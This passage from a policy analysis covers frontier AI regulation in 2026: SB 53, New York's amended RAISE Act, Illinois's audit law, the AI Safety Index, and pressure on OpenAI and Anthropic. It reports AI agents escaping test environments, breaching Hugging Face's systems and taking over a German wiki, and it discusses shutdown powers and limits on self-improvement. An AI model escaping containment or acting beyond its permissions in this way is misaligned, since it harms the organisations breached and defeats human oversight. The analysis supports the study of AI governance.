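Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic gives another reason to doubt that the law was decisive. Both had signed the Code and were subject to SB 53, so they had the same legal duties. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work, while Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Their legal duties alone cannot explain why only OpenAI paused. Differences in their models and in the incidents they had suffered probably explain more. The law could still have mattered if it required a pause only in OpenAI's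 circumstances, but OpenAI did not claim that it did.

OpenAI has also asked for rules requiring all laboratories to show that their safeguards work before they pass agreed limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company believes its own pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI would have much less need for such rules if the Code already forced its competitors to hold back in the same circumstances.

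### Other reasons to test more and release later

#### The federal government

In June 2026, the US government changed release decisions much more directly than California or the EU had. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events.

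Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the administration then asked OpenAI, because of security concerns, to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let the government approve access customer by customer. SB 53 gives California no comparable power to approve customers or block a release. The Commission has been able to order a withdrawal only since August, and it had not done so by early December.

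These interventions make later decisions harder to explain. A company that has seen the government withdraw a competitor's models has good reason to restrict its own next release before being told to. This could be part of why OpenAI staged access to Astra's cyber capabilities, although the reason it gave was the model's capability. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview two months before the June order, so these interventions cannot have caused that decision.

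#### Politics, liability and customers

OpenAI also made its announcements under political pressure. TechSpot noted that the company's August slowdown came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A public display of restraint would have been useful to OpenAI on both occasions. But its security work had begun immediately after the July breach, so these events may explain the timing and tone of the announcements better than they explain the work.

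Liability is another plausible cause. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about its risks. On 18 November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents allegedly escaped from test environments, and asked the court to require safeguards. EconoTimes' notice of the lawsuit does not name the statute, so it is not evidence that the state has begun to enforce SB 53. The suit came too late to explain the changes in August and September, but the Attorney General's earlier investigation could have contributed to them.

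Customers probably give developers reasons both to adopt safety measures and to limit them. A business that lets an agent work in its systems does not want one that lies or exceeds its instructions, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra could have been sensible even without a regulator. But OpenAI also warned Astra's users that extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and too many interruptions would send them to a competitor. Commercial pressure therefore supports better-behaved models more reliably than it supports safeguards that customers notice.

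### The AI Safety Index before and after SB 53

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index comes closest to a repeated measure of overall safety practice. For the July 2026 edition, seven independent experts graded nine companies on evidence organised into 37 indicators and six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The evidence came from public documents and a survey of the companies, with a cutoff of 3 June. The experts gave each area a letter grade, and the Institute converted the grades to a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A) and averaged them.

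The previous edition came out in December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, so the two editions allow a rough before-and-after comparison. The December scores in the table come from Fortune (2025). Most of the July scores come from eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), and those for xAI and DeepSeek come from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
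|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Top three, C+ or C | 1st, C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Top three, C+ or C | 2nd, C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Top three, C+ or C | 3rd, C (2.01) |
| xAI | 4th, in the D range | 7th, F (0.65) |
| Meta | 6th, in the D range | 4th |
| DeepSeek | 7th, in the D range | 8th, F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 8th, in the D range | 5th or 6th |
| Mistral | Not graded | 9th, F |

If SB 53 had raised minimum safety standards, the lowest-ranked companies should have gained on the leaders. Only Meta and Alibaba Cloud clearly moved up the ranking. Alibaba Cloud's rise is weak evidence for SB 53, because the company still had no published safety framework and the Institute attributed its rating largely to Chinese regulation. xAI, which says its framework complies with SB 53, fell from a D to an F in the California law's first six months. The leaders' grades barely changed, so the gap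 between Anthropic and xAI grew.

The Institute criticised xAI's conduct as well as its documents. It found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure that connected a breach of xAI's danger thresholds to a decision about release. That connection is the core of the Code's rule on acceptable risk. xAI added criteria for acceptable risk to its framework on 30 June, after the Institute's cutoff for evidence, so the Institute might judge this more favourably in a later edition. But in early 2026 xAI published safety reports more regularly while its overall grade fell, as one would expect if the laws mainly affected disclosure.

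Meta's rise is also difficult to credit to SB 53. Meta failed in the first edition, in 2024, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. It had already reached the D range by December 2025, before the California duties began, so the law may have helped it keep improving but did not start the improvement. The Institute particularly praised one aspect of Meta's documents, their more detailed account of risks, and one practice, rewarding outsiders who find flaws related to catastrophic risk.

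The Index has serious limits for this purpose. The experts grade against an absolute standard, but each chooses how much weight to give each piece of evidence. If one of the seven experts lowered a company from C to F in every area, its score would fall by 2/7, or about 0.29, which is slightly more than the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Small changes between editions therefore mean little, although the gap between Anthropic and xAI is far too large to be explained by one expert's grading.

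The grades also cover matters that the frontier laws do not regulate, so a company could improve its testing for biological weapons and still get a worse overall grade. Reviewers criticised companies' military work and their leaders' public statements, and xAI's scandal over sexual images may have lowered its grade for current harms. eWEEK cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

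The Index may also influence the companies it measures. The Future of Life Institute intends it to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", and advises each company on how to raise its grade with fairly modest effort. Companies that answer the survey can supply evidence that outsiders would otherwise miss, but only five of the eight answered it for the December edition. A better grade could therefore result from a new law, pressure from the Index or a fuller survey response.

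## New York, Illinois and the pressure to extend California's law

SB 53 can also affect developers through the laws that other states model on it. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill before California acted, then rewrote it to match SB 53. Illinois copied most of the text in 2026 but added a requirement for a yearly independent audit. By November, California officials were recommending rules stricter than any the three states had enacted.

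### How New York's bill came to match California's

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to publish documents and also limited what they could do. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and required them to hire an independent auditor every year. The amendments of March 2026 removed both provisions, according to the law firm Cooley's comparison of the two versions, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*.

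| Subject | Original act | Amended act |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Spent over $5 million on computing for one frontier model and over $100 million in total | Annual revenue above $500 million, affiliates included |
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, or a model distilled from one (trained to imitate it) | Over 10^26 operations |
| Harm covered | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
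| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | No prohibition |
| Independent audit | Every year | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors, subcontractors and officers | None in the act |
| Transparency report on each model | None | Required |
| Summaries of internal-use assessments | None | Every three months |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

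Some of the changes made the act stricter by covering smaller disasters and requiring a report on each new model. But the changes also removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases, which was the provision most likely to change a release decision directly. Unlike the audit, the ban would have been hard to enforce, because a court would have had to decide how much risk is unreasonable for a kind of disaster that has not yet happened.

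The revenue test also left a gap. A laboratory that spent $2 billion training frontier models but had no product to sell would have been a large developer under the original act. Under the amended act, it would need no safety framework, however capable its models were.

Governor Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The law firm Davis Polk points out that this was about a week after President Trump's executive order against burdensome state AI laws. Federal pressure may have made it more attractive to match a law already in force. California's text also gave Hochul the more specific wording she had asked for. But Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that California had weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. New York adopted the weakened text, so most of its law is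 no stricter than California's.

### What New York added, and who is preparing for it

New York went further than California mainly in administration. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the previous five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company that does not file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any fees it owes. The requirement resembles a licence, but a developer meets it by filing a form and paying its share of supervision costs, whether or not its models are safe.

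The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services must publish a list of the developers that file. California has no equivalent list, so outsiders have to work out for themselves which companies must publish a framework under its law.

The office's power to make rules could matter more, because New York could use it to fix some weaknesses in the copied text without passing another act. For example, the office could adopt Zhu's proposal that companies list every material change to their frameworks. It probably could not widen the definition of a critical safety incident, because the legislature wrote that definition into the statute.

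New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's but will rarely apply, because New York copied California's definition of a reportable incident and few events like the summer's breaches meet it. If Anthropic's three incidents had been reportable in New York, its report would have been due three days before it published its account. OpenAI went public within 72 hours, the day after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach.

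Developers have shown little public sign of preparing for January 2027. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework two months after Hochul signed the amendments, but presented it as a document for California and the EU. Anthropic wrote its compliance framework for SB 53 and unspecified "other regulatory requirements". Both companies may still be prepared, because Davis Polk advises developers to reuse their California compliance work, and much of the remaining preparation, such as faster incident procedures and lists of owners, would happen in private. The first good public evidence will be the office's list and anything companies add to their frameworks to meet New York's requirement that they describe their practices "in detail".

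### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois was the first state to require an outside party to check a developer's compliance. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Senate Bill 315, on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026). He did so despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

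The Illinois act's disclosure statements and whistleblower protections start on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days before its audit duty begins. Because no audit duty applies before 2028, the act cannot yet have produced any audits.

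Each year, the auditor must assess whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also examine the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority. The developer must give the auditor unredacted copies of published documents and any other material the auditor reasonably needs. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

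An audit checks whether a company follows its own rules, not whether those rules are safe. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for biological risk, and releases five models in a year. Under SB 53, outsiders can read five transparency reports but cannot see the test records. An auditor could find that the company never ran the tests on the fourth model. But if the company had promised to act only when a model could design a new pathogen without any help, the auditor could still confirm that it had kept this very weak promise.

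Even so, an audit could make violations much more expensive. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to skip a promised test, a public case would cost $91 million and had a 10% chance of happening, because outsiders noticed half of all violations and the state pursued a fifth of those. If audits raised the share noticed to 90%, the chance of a case would rise to 18%:

0.18 × $91 million = $16.4 million.

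That exceeds the $13 million the developer would save by skipping the test. Without an audit, the expected cost is only $9.1 million. The calculation assumes that auditors find most violations and that prosecutors treat those cases like any others. It also leaves out the main way a company could respond, which is to make promises too vague for an auditor to test.

The scope of the audit may also leave a gap. In the bill text on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* page, the audit covers the section on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements, while incident reporting is in a different section. Law firms describe the audit as covering compliance with the whole act. If the narrower text applies, an auditor would not have to check whether a company had failed to report a critical safety incident.

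Auditor independence is another difficulty. The developer and auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and payment must not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient. Auditors are also scarce. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. To protect its secrets, a developer may also restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises.

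San Francisco Public Press' *California pushes AI regulation as experts reveal looming dangers* reported that California's early draft delayed audits until 2030 so that companion legislation could set auditing standards. Illinois chose an earlier date and left the standards mostly to general auditing practice. Late amendments to the Illinois bill moved the date from 2027 to 2028 and clarified auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of company information. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that these changes responded to concerns from Anthropic, among others. Anthropic's involvement suggests that developers can accept an audit when they have some influence over its terms.

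### OpenAI asks California for a stricter law

On 21 August 2026, a month after admitting responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI was the first major laboratory to request changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

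OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, it warned that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot." It later supported the New York and Illinois laws. It calls this strategy "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible protections that eventually become a national standard.

The favourable explanation for the change is that OpenAI learned from the breach. Its models had caused harm before release, a stage at which SB 53 requires no public report. Nathan Calvin of Encode mocked OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 but welcomed the request. He said the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers, so it helps to hear it from OpenAI.

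The less favourable explanation is that the rule would burden OpenAI's rivals more than OpenAI. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, who said the rule could create a regulatory "moat" by imposing costs on smaller developers. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary and that both explanations could be true.

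The moat argument is weaker for start-ups than for large competitors. Few small companies train models with more than 10^26 operations, and California could limit the new duty to developers with revenue above $500 million. OpenAI already pays for its expanded monitoring, so a legal requirement would add little to its costs but could add a good deal to those of a large competitor with weaker monitoring. That would benefit OpenAI, but it would also raise the minimum standard, which is the purpose of a safety law.

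The wording of OpenAI's request is more suspect than the motive. OpenAI proposed to define serious incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition closely fits the Hugging Face breach but would not cover the earlier warning signs inside OpenAI's own systems. It might also exclude the takeover of the German wiki, if OpenAI's agents compromised no confidential information there. OpenAI publicly confirmed the wiki takeover two weeks after making the request.

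The request came in the last days of California's legislative session and apparently did not lead to an amendment. The legislature did pass two auditing bills, which Newsom signed in September. SB 813 creates a system of state-approved independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Neither requires a developer to undergo an audit, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an SB 813 audit is relevant to the company's liability but does not settle it.

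### From a voluntary pact to proposed state controls

On 4 September, the legislators who wrote the three state laws, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, called on AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework without waiting for another law. Third parties would verify it. In a statement carried by KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), they said that the pact should not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond.

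A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. A pact could address this problem, which disclosure laws do not. But the companies would write the terms, and under the legislators' proposal no state could penalise a company that withdrew. The industry's record on voluntary promises, including those it made at Seoul, is reason to doubt that every company would keep to the pact.

Newsom moved towards binding rules two weeks later. In State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, he gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to AI safety law. The agency had to consider at least four ideas:

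- placing independent verification organisations inside large developers' laboratories;
- requiring independent verification of frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and regular checks that it works;
- making developers report a wider range of loss-of-control incidents.

The order gave the state until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations, but changed no developer's duties. It also reopened questions that Newsom had appeared to settle. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that the order revived parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024, including the kill switch.

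The recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, would largely abandon the principle that developers write their own rules. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order a developer to shut down a model immediately in an emergency, and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

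Several of these ideas had appeared in earlier bills:

| Idea | Earlier proposal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory independent audits | SB 1047; early SB 53; original RAISE Act | Law in Illinois, from 2028; recommended in California |
| Ability to shut down a model | SB 1047 | Recommended in California, with state power to order it |
| A limit on release beyond the developer's own rules | Original RAISE Act | California report recommends state safety standards |
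| Reports of loss of control without injury | July 2025 draft of SB 53, if it caused financial or property damage | California report recommends wider reporting |

The shutdown power would be most useful for models that run only on a developer's own servers. OpenAI says it can already halt a research model in under a minute, so the power would mainly let the state order a shutdown. A shutdown would have much less effect on copies of the weights that outsiders had already downloaded or stolen.

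A cap on recursive self-improvement would be harder to write. Developers already use models for much of their research, and the state would need a way to measure when people no longer meaningfully direct that research. One possible measure is the share of changes to training code that a human expert reviews, but California does not require developers to report it.

*What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026) collects reactions that are favourable because the governor's office selected them, but they identify some details of the report. Charlie Bullock of LawAI noted that the report leaves the legislature to decide who chooses and pays the verification organisations, the same issue that could weaken Illinois's audits. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, supported treating a company as a large developer if it invests heavily in AI research, whatever its revenue. That would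 close the gap New York opened when it adopted California's revenue test.

Newsom will leave these decisions to his successor. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature from January on safety standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. Moses points out that new California laws usually take effect the following January, and that an earlier start normally requires a two-thirds vote. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would therefore take effect in January 2028, when Illinois's audits begin.

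### What uniform rules gain and lose

The main benefit of similar laws in the three states is easier compliance. A developer can use nearly the same framework and transparency reports in all of them, and Latham & Watkins expect existing compliance programmes to need only modest adjustments for Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine consider this a de facto national standard because developers offer their models nationwide. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market. Shared rules also let companies spend more time testing models and less time reconciling definitions, and make their documents easier to compare.

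There is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws, argues that mandated transparency suits a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Ziosi and colleagues also defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, but say it should not be the last step. The two positions are compatible if legislatures revise the rules as evidence comes in.

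Copying California's law makes that revision harder. All three states use the same computing threshold, revenue test and definition of a critical safety incident, so three legislatures would now have to correct the definition. Pritzker signed the Illinois act ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach that exposed the definition's weakness. If New York had kept its original coverage of distilled models, or Illinois had required reports of every intrusion into another company's systems, officials could have learned whether those rules were worth copying.

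Even very different state laws would provide limited evidence about how each law affects developers' conduct. Economists can study minimum wages by comparing workers on either side of a state border, but frontier developers mostly train one model and release it nationwide, so they face every state's rules at once. Differences between the laws are more useful for testing regulators' methods, for example by checking whether an auditor finds violations that outsiders miss.

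When developers use one framework for several states, one state can tighten the rules without waiting for the others. For example, if an Illinois auditor finds in 2028 that a developer broke a commitment in a framework it also uses for California, California's Attorney General could use that finding as evidence under SB 53.
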